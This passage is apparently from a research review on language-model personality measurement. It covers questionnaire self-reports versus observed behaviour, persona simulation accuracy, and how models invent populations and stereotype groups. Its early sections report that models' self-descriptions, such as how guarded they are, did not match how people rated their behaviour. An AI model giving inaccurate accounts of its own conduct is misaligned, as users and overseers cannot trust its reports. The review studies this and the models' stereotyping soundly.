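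| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to and engages with the user) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious and refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
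| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Guardedness is the most informative case because human and model judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, so there was a real difference to predict. The models' self-reports did not predict it. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

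Verbosity was the partial exception. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings. That is fairly good, because the ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, which caps any correlation with them at about √0.31, or 0.56. But the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70, and self-reported verbosity barely correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

For responsiveness, ratings by model judges supported the self-reports much more strongly (0.53) than human ratings did (0.18). A researcher who relied on the model judges would have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate. This is a reason to be cautious about using one language model to check another, though the difference was only just significant and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

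The questionnaire's results also depended on the format of its items. Besides the rating-scale items, Contreras had written 60 items that described a situation and offered four possible responses. The two formats covered the same habits, but their rankings of the models were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.07. Part of the gap between scores and behaviour may therefore come from the change in format, and if the two formats don't predict each other, it would be hard for either to predict open conversation.

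### Questionnaires and generated text

Song and colleagues compared questionnaires with how likely a model is to produce particular replies, which is closer to ordinary chatbot use. They used an existing dataset of 104 real requests, each with five ready-made replies. For that dataset, 681 people had said how closely the replies resembled their own thinking. A reply counted as agreeable if agreeable people identified with it more than others did.

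For each of eight open models, the researchers calculated the probability of every reply and averaged the logarithms:

$$\text{trait score} = \frac{L_1 + L_2 + \dots + L_n}{n}$$

Here *n* is the number of requests with at least one reply that expresses the trait, and each *L* is the average log-probability of the replies to one request that express it. If a request has two agreeable replies with log-probabilities of −40 and −44, its *L* for agreeableness is −42. The model's agreeableness score is the average of *L* over these *n* requests.

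The researchers then compared how the two methods ranked the five traits within each model. The 44-item and 10-item versions of the Big Five Inventory agreed well, with an average rank correlation of 0.77. The average correlation between the 44-item version and the reply probabilities was only 0.26, with individual models ranging from −0.50 to 0.90. A ranking of five traits is crude, but the gap was significant across the eight models and also appeared in a test of ten values, such as benevolence and power.

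An agreeable model should favour agreeable replies to many different requests. But in the models, the trait a reply expressed explained no more of the variation in its probability than random labels would. People's questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, and Song and colleagues confirmed this on participants whose data they had not used to link replies to traits. The requests and replies can therefore measure some of what questionnaires measure, at least in people.

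The researchers also told seven of the models to answer as, for example, a young or right-wing person. On the longer values questionnaire, the models' answers mostly shifted in the same direction as the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, was 0.60 for these answers and −0.03 for the reply probabilities.

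These results and the group's experiment on reworded items suggest that recognizable questions make models look more consistent than they are. Disguising what the items measured also brought the questionnaire results somewhat closer to the reply probabilities.

The method still doesn't show what a model would write on its own. When the researchers mixed the five ready-made replies with ten the model had generated, the most probable ready-made reply typically ranked fourth out of 15. The best ready-made replies were therefore plausible, but the others may have been ones the model would hardly ever give. The probability of a whole reply also depends on its length and style, which can hide a modest preference for agreeable content, although adjusting for length did not remove the gap.

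### How weak a link could these studies detect?

A result near zero is weak evidence against a link if the study would probably have missed a real one. The table shows roughly how large a correlation must be for each comparison to detect it 80% of the time, assuming independent observations and the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Comparison | Number of observations | Correlation detected 80% of the time |
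|---|---|---|
| Runs of one model on one task (Han and colleagues) | 27 | 0.52 |
| Differences between models (Kocielnik and colleagues) | 11 | 0.76 |
| Differences between models (Contreras) | 25 | 0.53 |

All three figures are far above the 0.20 typical of people. Detecting a link that weak across models would take nearly 200 models, and more if many came from the same families. Zierahn and colleagues gave a Big Five inventory to 244 models, so a sample that large is feasible, but researchers would also have to measure the models' behaviour.

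Kocielnik and colleagues pooled results from all 11 models to estimate how well the Big Five predicted changes within a model. Their best estimates for the card game, sycophancy and honesty were 0.06 or 0.07, with confidence intervals that reached 0.18, 0.21 and 0.19. They conclude that the Big Five "does not predict at all in this design", but these intervals are consistent with a link almost as strong as the one in people. With personas, openness correlated at 0.21 with the number of cards turned over in the same conversation, a result the researchers call suggestive.

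The models' traits also varied very little. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the Big Five Inventory in another conversation under the same settings, without personas, the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.01 to 0.10. Most of the variation in a model's trait scores was therefore noise, which can't predict behaviour in a new conversation. The same problem affects Han and colleagues' experiment, because they also created variation by changing system prompts, temperatures and seeds. Neither result rules out that a model with a truly different personality would behave differently.

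Comparing different models avoids this problem, but the evidence is limited. In Kocielnik and colleagues' data, models with higher average neuroticism took fewer risks, as expected. Models with higher openness scores showed more implicit bias, the opposite of the human pattern. These were two of eight such tests on only 11 models.

The negative results are more useful to someone who wants to replace behavioural tests with a questionnaire. The confidence interval for Contreras's average correlation between self-reports and human ratings had an upper limit of 0.18. Even a correlation of 0.18 would mean that self-reports explained only about 3% of the differences between models in rated behaviour, which is too little to help a hospital choose a cautious chatbot.

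These conclusions cover a narrow range of behaviour. The tasks involved choosing a number, answering yes or no, sorting words or writing a single reply, whereas companies now use models as agents that work through long tasks with software tools. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) studies such agents by starting with their behaviour rather than a questionnaire. It combines many records of each model's actions and looks for consistent habits that distinguish it from other models.

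## How well can a model answer as a person with an assigned personality?

Language models are good at answering a questionnaire as an assigned personality, partly because the prompt often describes that personality in nearly the same terms as the questions. Groups of these personas resemble groups of people much less closely. Their average scores are often close to human averages, but the spread of scores is usually wrong, and the traits correlate differently than they do in people. Most of the detailed comparisons used models from 2023 and 2024, although a 2026 test of 37 newer models found some of the same problems.

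### Ways of assigning a personality

Researchers usually assign a personality by describing it in the prompt. *From Representations to Behaviors* (2026) also lists methods that change the model itself, such as further training, editing its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or altering its internal activity as it answers. The studies below all use prompts, which work with any chatbot. These invented examples are all for one person, a shy and anxious accountant.

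| Method | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Adjectives | You are very shy, very quiet and extremely nervous. |
| Trait scores | Your extraversion is 2 out of 5 and your neuroticism is 5 out of 5. |
| Item answers | You gave "Keep in the background" a 5 and "Am the life of the party" a 1. |
| Life description | I do the accounts for a small firm. I eat lunch at my desk. I check the locks twice before bed. |
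| Demographic profile | You are a 41-year-old married accountant with a degree and two children. |
| Interview | Asked about a proud moment, you said: "I gave a talk at work, though I hardly slept the week before." |

Adjectives, trait scores and item answers state the personality outright. A life description only hints at it, and a demographic profile reveals very little.

The wording around the description also affects the answers. The basic template in *PTCBENCH* (2026) lists the persona's traits and then tells the model that it is taking a personality test. A similar announcement made GPT-4's answers more flattering in Salecha and colleagues' experiment.

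### When agreement is circular

If a prompt describes someone as very shy and an item asks whether they are outgoing, the model only has to recognize that shy and outgoing are opposites. An answer that fits the description shows that the model understood the words and followed the instruction, but not that it can work out how a shy person would answer anything else. Standard items make the task easy. Song and colleagues used a program that compares the meanings of sentences to match items from two questionnaires to traits or values, and it matched 77–81% of them correctly.

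In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models 826 sets of yes-or-no answers to a 24-item Eysenck questionnaire and asked the models to invent a person to fit each set. The personas then took the same questionnaire. One description contained the phrase "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", which closely matches the item "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?"

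GPT-4o's personas averaged 2.16 for extraversion on a scale from 0 to 6, close to the 2.26 in the original answers, and alpha was 1.00 after rounding. Their standard deviation was 2.85. The largest possible value with that average is about 2.88, so nearly every persona must have scored 0 or 6. The original answers were almost as polarized. GPT-4o had also produced those, in an earlier simulation, so the comparison included no answers from real people.

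Amidei and colleagues also gave the personas the Big Five Inventory, and extraversion scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.94 to 0.99. A second questionnaire rules out simple copying of answers. But the test is still circular, because a persona described as rarely staying in the background will agree that they are outgoing.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the ability of large language models to emulate personality*, instead had GPT-4 play real people with known Big Five profiles. Its scores agreed very closely with the people's own. This is better evidence, but GPT-4 still had the personality in its prompt. A harder test is whether the simulated scores predict something else about the person. Their predictions were better when the prompt also included demographic details, although these details changed how well some traits matched. GPT-4's role-playing also became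 less reliable as the roles became more complex.

### Averages and spread

The most detailed comparison with human data is in *Not Yet*, by Wang, Zou and colleagues, who collected answers to the 60-item BFI-2 from 1,559 people and from about 300 personas for each combination of model and method. The life descriptions came from PersonaChat, a collection of five-sentence self-descriptions by crowdworkers. One begins "I wear a lot of leather. I have boots I always wear." The adjective prompts followed a method that Serapio-García and colleagues devised, which uses 104 adjectives and nine levels of intensity. One prompt was "You are extremely friendly, extremely energetic, extremely assertive, extremely bold, and extremely active."

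The table leaves out GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models.

| | People | GPT-4, life descriptions | GPT-4, adjectives | Llama 3, life descriptions | Llama 3, adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in trait means, in points | | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Average error in standard deviations, in points | | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Average correlation between traits, ignoring the sign | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
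| Fit of the five-trait structure (1 is perfect) | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

The trait averages were off by 0.3 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale. Single items had larger errors, 0.5 to 0.6 points, because a trait score averages many items and some of their errors cancel out. A researcher trying to find good items would therefore learn less from these personas than the trait averages suggest.

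De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024), in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research*, obtained a more favourable result. They had GPT-4 invent 2,000 personas, such as a 24-year-old graphic designer who always carries a sketchbook. A later version of GPT-4 then rated each persona ten times on a ten-item Big Five questionnaire. The items' average ratings correlated at 0.93 with those from a published human study.

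That figure is less impressive than it looks, because with only ten items, a few obvious ones can produce a high correlation. People tend to agree that they do a thorough job, for example, and deny that they are lazy. GPT-4 also exaggerated this pattern. Its averages were 4.89 for "does a thorough job" and 1.17 for "tends to be lazy", with standard deviations of about 0.25, so almost none of the 2,000 personas were careless.

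A model's default personality shows even more when it is assigned a demographic profile. Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the backgrounds of 1,000 people from a BBC personality survey, including age, occupation, income and number of children. The models' answers clustered around 2 or 4, whichever was more desirable. The simulated trait scores differed from the real person's by about 0.6 points on average, and by more for people who were disagreeable, disorganized, introverted or anxious. Some of this error is unavoidable, because demographics are only weakly related to personality.

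In *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (2026), Carpi and De Vincenzo compared GPT-4 Turbo with 111 Italian students and found the same lack of variety. The students' answers to most items had standard deviations above 1.2. When the model answered repeatedly as an Italian university student, its answers hardly varied on several items. Adding an age, gender, field of study, housing situation and job status to the persona increased the spread, but not to the human level.

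When personas are described with adjectives, researchers can make their scores vary as much as they want by choosing how many are "extremely" outgoing and how many only "a bit". A realistic standard deviation is therefore weak evidence of a realistic simulation. In *Not Yet*, GPT-4's personas also tended to vary least on the traits where people varied most. Across the five traits, the correlation between human and persona variation was −0.92 for personas based on life descriptions and −0.82 for those based on adjectives.

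Newer models still use too little of the scale. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had answered questionnaires about their work. The standard deviation within one respondent's answers was 0.79 for the models and 1.19 for the employees. This doesn't measure variation between respondents, and the questionnaires did not cover the Big Five, but the result suggests that the problem remains in better models.

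### Correlations between traits and factor structure

In *Not Yet*, agreeableness and openness correlated at 0.20 among people and 0.78 among Llama 3's adjective personas. Higher correlations mean the simulated traits were less distinct from each other, although the paper describes them as more distinct.

The adjective prompts probably explain much of this. Each one described a single trait, so the model had to fill in the other four, and it may have made an extremely kind character curious and hard-working as well. Petrov and colleagues also found correlations well above human levels when they used 150 short life descriptions, which leave most of a personality unspecified.

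Models also seem to merge darker traits. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, from the newsletter Beautiful Minds, reports that in a 2026 study GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek played Machiavellians, narcissists, psychopaths and sadists as much the same character when they faced moral dilemmas.

Other correlations had the wrong sign. Among de Winter and colleagues' personas, extraverts were less conscientious (a correlation of −0.26), whereas published research finds a correlation of 0.21. Extraversion had a correlation of 0.50 with psychopathy, compared with about zero in people. Some correlations were realistic, such as the one between age and conscientiousness (0.27, compared with 0.24 in people). The correlations changed when the researchers repeated the test with new sets of personas, including "realistic" people and film characters, so they depend on the personas as well as on the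 model.

Giving the model more detail about a person can make the correlations between traits less realistic. In Carpi and De Vincenzo's study, the pattern of correlations modestly resembled the students' pattern when GPT-4 Turbo answered as a generic student (0.37), but hardly resembled it when the model answered as specific students (0.08). The difference is uncertain because these figures compare only ten correlations, estimated from 111 students and two items per trait.

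De Winter and colleagues found that the items formed five very clean groups, one for each trait, perhaps partly because they averaged ten ratings of every persona and showed the model both items for each trait in the same prompt. In *Not Yet*, the five-trait structure fitted the personas in the table worse than it fitted people. GPT-3.5's life-description personas fitted slightly better than people (0.86), although some of their answers made little sense. In these personas, trust correlated at −0.87 with compassion, compared with 0.70 in people.

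Petrov and colleagues explain that poor data can pass such a test because, if the items are only weakly related, there are few strong correlations that could contradict the expected structure. For GPT-4 with demographic profiles, the analysis failed altogether.

*Not Yet* also reports that Tucker's congruence coefficient, which compares the pattern of links between traits and their components, was above 0.95 for all five traits with every model and method. This is weak reassurance, because each trait had only three components and the coefficient ignores the overall strength of the links. Any two sets of three positive numbers will usually score high on this measure.

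GPT-4 made the opposite error when Wang, Zhao and colleagues had it play people with known Big Five profiles, producing factors that were more distinct than those of the real people. This may be because the prompts described all five traits, so GPT-4 didn't have to guess any. Simulated traits therefore seem to merge when the prompt leaves some of them out.

### Why very consistent answers are a fault

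Simulated answers should be as inconsistent as real ones, so a higher alpha in simulated data than in real data is not an improvement, even though psychologists want a scale to have a high alpha. A person's answers may be inconsistent because they trust their friends but not strangers, misread an item or think of a bad week at work, and a questionnaire has to work in spite of this.

The four trust items of the BFI-2 show how large the difference can be. Their alpha was 0.80 for people and 0.97 for GPT-4's adjective personas. For a scale with *k* items, the average correlation between items is roughly

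$$\bar r = \frac{\alpha}{k - (k-1)\alpha}$$

This gives 0.50 for people and 0.89 for the personas. Someone using the personas to shorten the questionnaire would conclude that the four items are nearly interchangeable and that one would be enough, even though in people each item measures something the others miss.

Exaggerated correlations also mislead researchers who are planning a study. Agreeableness and conscientiousness had a correlation of 0.33 in people and 0.73 among the same GPT-4 personas. A researcher needs about 12 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.73 at the usual significance threshold, and about 70 to detect one of 0.33. A study of people planned from the simulated data would therefore have too few participants and would probably miss the correlation.

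Simulated data can also contain effects not found in human data. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested seven pathways in which one characteristic might influence another through a third. None was significant in the human data, but four were in the simulated data. When scoring a model's realism, they penalize an alpha above the human value just as they do one below it.

### What happens outside the questionnaire

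In Han and colleagues' study, models assigned an agreeable persona described themselves as agreeable but were no more likely to give way to a user. Similar gaps between self-description and behavior appear in what personas write.

In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality*, Molchanova, Mikhailova and colleagues (2025) assigned GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Mixtral 8x22B a score from 1 to 5 on one trait and asked them questions about topics such as their preferences. A classifier based on GPT-4o then judged which level of the trait each text expressed, and the researchers checked the classifier's judgments against human ratings of 288 texts.

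The models conveyed openness well at both high and low levels. Several wrote as agreeable people even when prompted for low agreeableness, and most wrote as calm people when prompted for high neuroticism. Nearly half of the neuroticism texts contained no detectable sign of the trait. When prompted for a middle score, models often wrote text that leaned towards their usual end of the scale. GPT-4o did best on neuroticism, with only a slight bias towards calm.

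The classifier may account for some of the neuroticism result, since it was least accurate on this trait. The human raters also agreed with each other least about it. However, 16% of the word patterns that raters took as signs of personality came from the prompt. Tests based on generated text can therefore be circular too, if a persona with high openness repeats the prompt's description of openness.

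Personas can also fade during a conversation. *Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, January 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on personas with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms. These symptoms are not a Big Five trait, but they are easy to describe and rate. Each model talked about its workday with a neutral partner for 18 turns and filled in a symptom questionnaire at three points. At the same points, GPT-5.1, Claude and Gemini used the observer version of the questionnaire to rate every conversation so far, including their own. Scores could range from 0 to 36.

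| Persona | Self-report, turn 6 | Self-report, turn 18 | Observer rating, turn 6 | Observer rating, turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | 28.2 | 28.4 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | 16.8 | 16.8 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Low symptoms | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| No persona | 14.9 | 15.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The self-reports stayed almost the same, while the observers saw fewer and fewer symptoms in the high and moderate personas. For the high personas, the observers' ratings fell most for GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and least for Claude (1.6 points). The stable self-reports are not strong evidence of a stable character, because the model still had the persona description each time it filled in the questionnaire and could answer from that, whatever it had written in between.

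Models without a persona reported moderate symptoms, but the observers saw almost none. The questionnaire alone would not have revealed this gap or the fading.

The fading is less certain. The conversation may have moved on to topics where symptoms were less likely to come up, and the observer models may have judged longer texts differently. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found close agreement between the model ratings and those of five psychologists, but they compared them only on 20 single-turn descriptions of a workday. The three observer models also agreed with each other less as the long conversations went on.

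### Interviews as a remedy

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality*, argue that more detailed and realistic profiles produce better simulations. *Personality Structured Interview for Large Language Model Simulation in Personality Research* (2025), from the same group as *Not Yet*, gets such detail by interviewing real people. It uses 32 open questions based on personality theory, such as "Can you describe an event that changed the trajectory of your life?" A chatbot interviewed 357 students and working adults for an average of 34 minutes each, and the participants also completed the BFI-2. GPT-4o and Llama 3 then read each transcript and answered the BFI-2 as that person.

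Having the model infer a personality from stories is less circular than having it repeat trait scores or item answers. The table shows how strongly the simulated scores correlated with people's own. The last column gives results from an earlier study by Park and colleagues, who used life interviews of up to two hours with 1,052 other people.

| Trait | GPT-4o, structured interview | Llama 3, structured interview | Life interview |
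|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Agreeableness | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Neuroticism | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Openness | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.48 |

These correlations are far below the 0.9 or more that circular tests produce, and they are probably a better guide to what models can infer about a person. GPT-4o's correlations with the short interview were about as high as the earlier study's with the long one, although the two studies interviewed different people. Scores that correlate moderately with a person's own can still be far from them. Llama 3's openness scores, for example, were off by an average of 1.27 points.

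With interviews, GPT-4o's personas tended to differ most on the traits where people differed most (a correlation of 0.69), whereas life descriptions and adjectives had produced negative correlations. The amount of variation was still wrong. On single items, GPT-4o's standard deviations were off by an average of 0.34 points when it used interviews and 0.16 when it used adjectives. This comparison used the 1,559 people from *Not Yet*, who were older on average than the interviewees, so even a perfect simulation would not have matched them exactly.

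The excessive consistency remained too. The models also answered questions about helpful and harmful behaviour at work. Except for openness, the links between these answers and the personality traits mostly ran in the same direction as in people but were often too strong.

Interviews also use up much of the time that simulating respondents is meant to save. Someone who spends 34 minutes talking to a chatbot could have completed an ordinary Big Five inventory in about ten. The method is worthwhile only if a model can later use the transcript to answer questions the person was never asked.

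## What kinds of people do models invent, and how do they portray social groups?

Many researchers who simulate a population let a model help decide who belongs to it. They give the model a few facts or test answers and ask it to invent a person who fits. The resulting populations are usually young, white and urban, and they differ so much between models that most of them must be wrong. When researchers name a social group, models sometimes describe its members as outsiders would and usually make them too similar to one another.

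### People invented from questionnaire answers

Amidei and colleagues had five models write a biography to fit each of their 826 sets of answers to the Eysenck questionnaire. The models also had to state the person's age, gender, sexual orientation, race, religion, occupation, politics and location, none of which the questionnaire asks about. Each model did this ten times, with nearly the same results each time. The table gives the average percentages.

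| Model | Women | Men | Non-binary | White | Heterosexual | Conservative | Agnostic or atheist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 45 | 29 | 99 | 70 | 0 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 89 | 100 | 0 | 95 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 9 | 3 | 62 | 97 | 1 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 78 | 0 | 99 | 100 | 43 | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33 | 24 |

Llama 3.2 3B invented a white heterosexual man for every set of answers. Claude's population was the most racially mixed, but only because 35% of it was Asian. It included no Black people. The personas were 28 to 32 years old on average, and most lived in large American cities. Amidei and colleagues call the populations "WEIRD", psychologists' abbreviation for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.

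There was no matching human population for comparison, so we can't tell what the percentages should have been. The simulated questionnaire answers came from *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, in which GPT-4o answered as 655 women and 171 men (79% female) with an average age of about 19. These simulated respondents were about ten years younger on average than the people the five models invented from their answers.

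The comparison between models still shows that some of them get the share of women wrong, because all five saw the same answers and their figures included 0%, 22% and 91%.

### Raising psychoticism to the maximum

Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give the highest possible score for either neuroticism or psychoticism. In Eysenck's theory, psychoticism is a personality trait that includes coldness, aggression, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy. A high score doesn't mean that someone has psychosis, although *Dopaminergic basis of the psychosis-prone personality* describes the full scale as a proposed measure of how prone a person is to it. That scale includes items on antisocial and criminal behaviour.

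The short version that Amidei and colleagues used has only six psychoticism items. Four cover whether the person worries about debt, worries about mistakes in their work, would take drugs with strange or dangerous effects, and thinks society should abolish marriage. The other two cover, in different words, whether the person would rather go their own way than follow rules. People's answers to these items don't correlate very strongly. *Resilience as a protective factor against depression in informal caregivers* reports alphas of 0.59 to 0.65 for the scale, below the usual minimum of 0.70.

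The next table shows the results when the researchers set all six answers to the high-psychoticism option and left the other 18 unchanged. The last column gives the average score when the personas took the questionnaire themselves. The original answers averaged 0.85.

| Model | Non-binary, before and after | Progressive, before and after | Psychoticism score reached, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% → 89% | 35% → 98% | 4.75 |
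| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% → 97% | 9% → 76% | 5.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.1% → 0.3% | 16% → 39% | 3.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0% → 0.4% | 37% → 70% | 4.50 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% → 0% | 65% → 99% | 2.75 |

In one case, a small change in the answers led GPT-4o to invent a different persona. From the original answers, it invented Alex Morgan, a 34-year-old heterosexual woman who works as a freelance writer in Boston. Raising the psychoticism score changed only four answers, so that the person no longer worried about debt or mistakes, would try dangerous drugs, and wanted to do away with marriage. From the new answers, GPT-4o invented Alex Carter, a 29-year-old non-binary artist in Portland, Oregon.

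Amidei and colleagues worry that such results portray minority identities as pathological, because psychoticism is associated with aggression and antisocial behaviour. They know of no research that links the trait to being LGBTQ+. But none of the six items mentions aggression or cruelty, and the prompt didn't name the trait, so GPT-4o and Claude may instead have associated non-binary people with rejecting marriage and rules, which is still a stereotype but a less damaging one. Changing the six answers one at a time would show which matter.

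In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) found that survey questions about social groups drew more negative stereotypes of these minorities from both people and models. For *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar and Gautam (2026) had models write stories about Indian professionals. The stories were generally more gender-stereotyped when the main character had Dark Triad traits rather than socially desirable ones, although this varied by model and language.

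GPT-3.5 may have added almost no non-binary people partly because its personas took on only about half of the psychoticism trait. That can't explain Llama 3.1 70B, whose personas scored nearly as high as GPT-4o's, so a model can express the trait without making its personas non-binary. Llama 3.1 70B instead raised the share of men from 78% to 94%, which fits a known tendency for men to score higher on psychoticism. (The paper's discussion attributes this rise to Llama 3.2 3B, but that model's personas included no women to begin with.)

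Raising neuroticism had smaller effects. The share of women rose from 88% to 98% in Claude's population, and the share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 40% in GPT-4o's. Among real people, women score only modestly higher than men on neuroticism on average, so the difference can't justify a population with almost no men.

The maximum-psychoticism condition is a stress test. No researcher would sample a population like this one, in which every persona was at the top of the scale and nearly all also claimed never to have cheated at a game or taken advantage of anyone. The baseline percentages are a better guide to ordinary use. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, and they differ too much from one another to indicate what a current model would do.

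### Why accurate trait scores did not help

When the baseline personas took the Eysenck questionnaire, most of their answers matched the ones the model had started from. GPT-4o's personas matched 98% of the psychoticism answers. This accuracy didn't protect against demographic distortion, because the questionnaire scores someone's habits and opinions and ignores who they are. If *t* stands for a set of answers and *d* for a demographic group, the share of the invented population in that group is

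$$P(d) = \sum_t P(d \mid t)\,P(t)$$

The researchers supplied the questionnaire answers, which determined *P(t)*. Retaking the questionnaire tests whether each biography preserved those answers. It does not test *P(d | t)*, the probability that someone with those answers belongs to the group, which the model supplied.

Suppose that 60% of the people who give a certain set of answers are women. A model that always picks the more likely gender will make all of them women, and every one could still match the original answers perfectly. Each guess is reasonable, but together they leave out the other 40%. Llama 3.2 3B's results look like an extreme case of this.

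*LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that simulated opinions became more skewed as models wrote more of each persona's details. In a simulation of the 2024 US presidential election, one type of model-written persona produced a Democratic sweep, although the Republicans won the real election.

Small changes to the prompt can matter too. In *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, GPT-4 invented a population from a prompt that used the word "profession" where an earlier one had used "occupation". The new population included 20 architects, 20 entrepreneurs and 15 graphic designers. When its members rated themselves on a list of adjectives, 44 of the adjectives got the same rating from every member, compared with 7 in the earlier population. The earlier population was also more carefully curated, so the change of word may not explain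 the whole difference.

A researcher can avoid much of this by taking the demographics from official statistics and letting the model write only the description. The chip company NVIDIA created a million Korean personas this way. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared them with the population register for April 2026. For any group defined by sex, age group and province, the share of personas was within 1.81 percentage points of the official share. Song and Hong point out that personas with accurate demographics can still give inaccurate answers. NVIDIA also treated some characteristics as unrelated, so the personas may combine them in unrealistic ways.

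### Speaking as an outsider

Including the right number of blind people in a simulated sample doesn't help if the model can't reproduce how blind people talk about their lives. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, tested this with 3,200 people and 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. They collected answers from people who had an identity and from people imitating it, such as white people answering as a Black person. They then told GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models to speak from the perspective of the same identity, and measured whether the models' answers were closer to those of the people who had the identity or those of the imitators.

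On the question of what it is like to have a given identity in American society, there were 24 comparisons per identity, using six measures of similarity on each of four models. The models' answers were significantly closer to those of imitators than to those of people with the identity in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for white people. On political questions, the same was true in more than half of the comparisons for people with impaired vision, non-binary people, women and Generation Z, but not for white people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase something positively.

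When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote that it could not fully see the crowds at the border. This is an example of an outsider's view, since a blind person asked about immigration policy would probably discuss the policy itself.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the training text is the cause. Writers rarely state their own identity, so a phrase like "a blind person" often comes from someone else writing about blind people. This would also explain the result for white people, who rarely mention their own race. The counts are weaker evidence than they look, because the six measures all score the same answers, so they aren't independent. Misportrayal was also common for only some identities.

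They describe the harm of speaking for others. For example, autistic people's wish for inclusion and less stigma has often been given less weight than the medical treatment that relatives and carers prefer. A simulated panel of disabled people could repeat this harm by giving a company the views that non-disabled people expect them to hold.

### Too little variety within a group

Wang and colleagues found that flattening (too little variety within a group) was much more widespread than misportrayal. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on every question and nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. For example, the models' non-binary personas often described how hard it is when people ignore their pronouns, while the human participants included someone who used both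 "he" and "they" and found the matter complicated.

Raising the temperature to 1.4 made GPT-4 write nonsense, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

Wang and colleagues blame the flattening of social groups on the training objective, which rewards a model for giving high probability to likely text. The objective is probably not the only cause, because a model does best on it by matching the full range of its training text, including rare views. Post-training may narrow the range further. Wang and colleagues also argue that flattening does the most harm to groups that others have long portrayed as all alike, and that it hides differences within a group, such as those between Black and white women.

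### Caricature

A model can also exaggerate what sets a group apart. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, define a caricature as a simulated answer that a reader could tell apart from an ordinary person's and that exaggerates the group's typical features at the expense of the topic. They had GPT-4 write as 15 personas in two settings, an online forum and an interview. The forum posts covered 30 pairs of topics, one general and one more specific in each pair, and GPT-4 wrote 100 responses for every combination of persona and topic.

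First they trained a classifier to distinguish each persona's responses from those of "a person". It did better than chance for every persona, and in the interviews it was right more than 95% of the time. They then measured exaggeration by comparing three kinds of text: the persona on the topic, an unspecified person on the topic, and the persona with no topic. For each kind, they calculated a similarity *c* that is higher when the text resembles the persona's typical language more than the topic's:

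$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{c_{\text{persona and topic}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}{c_{\text{persona only}} - c_{\text{topic only}}}$$

A score of 0 means the persona writes about computers as anyone would, and a score of 1 means it writes as if nobody had mentioned computers. If the three similarities are −0.05, −0.20 and 0.30, in the order above, the score is 0.15/0.50, or 0.3.

In the forum posts, exaggeration was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas and lowest for men and women. General topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones, perhaps because a vague topic gives the model little to write about besides the persona's identity. When the topic was computers and electronics, GPT-4's non-binary persona wrote mainly about identity.

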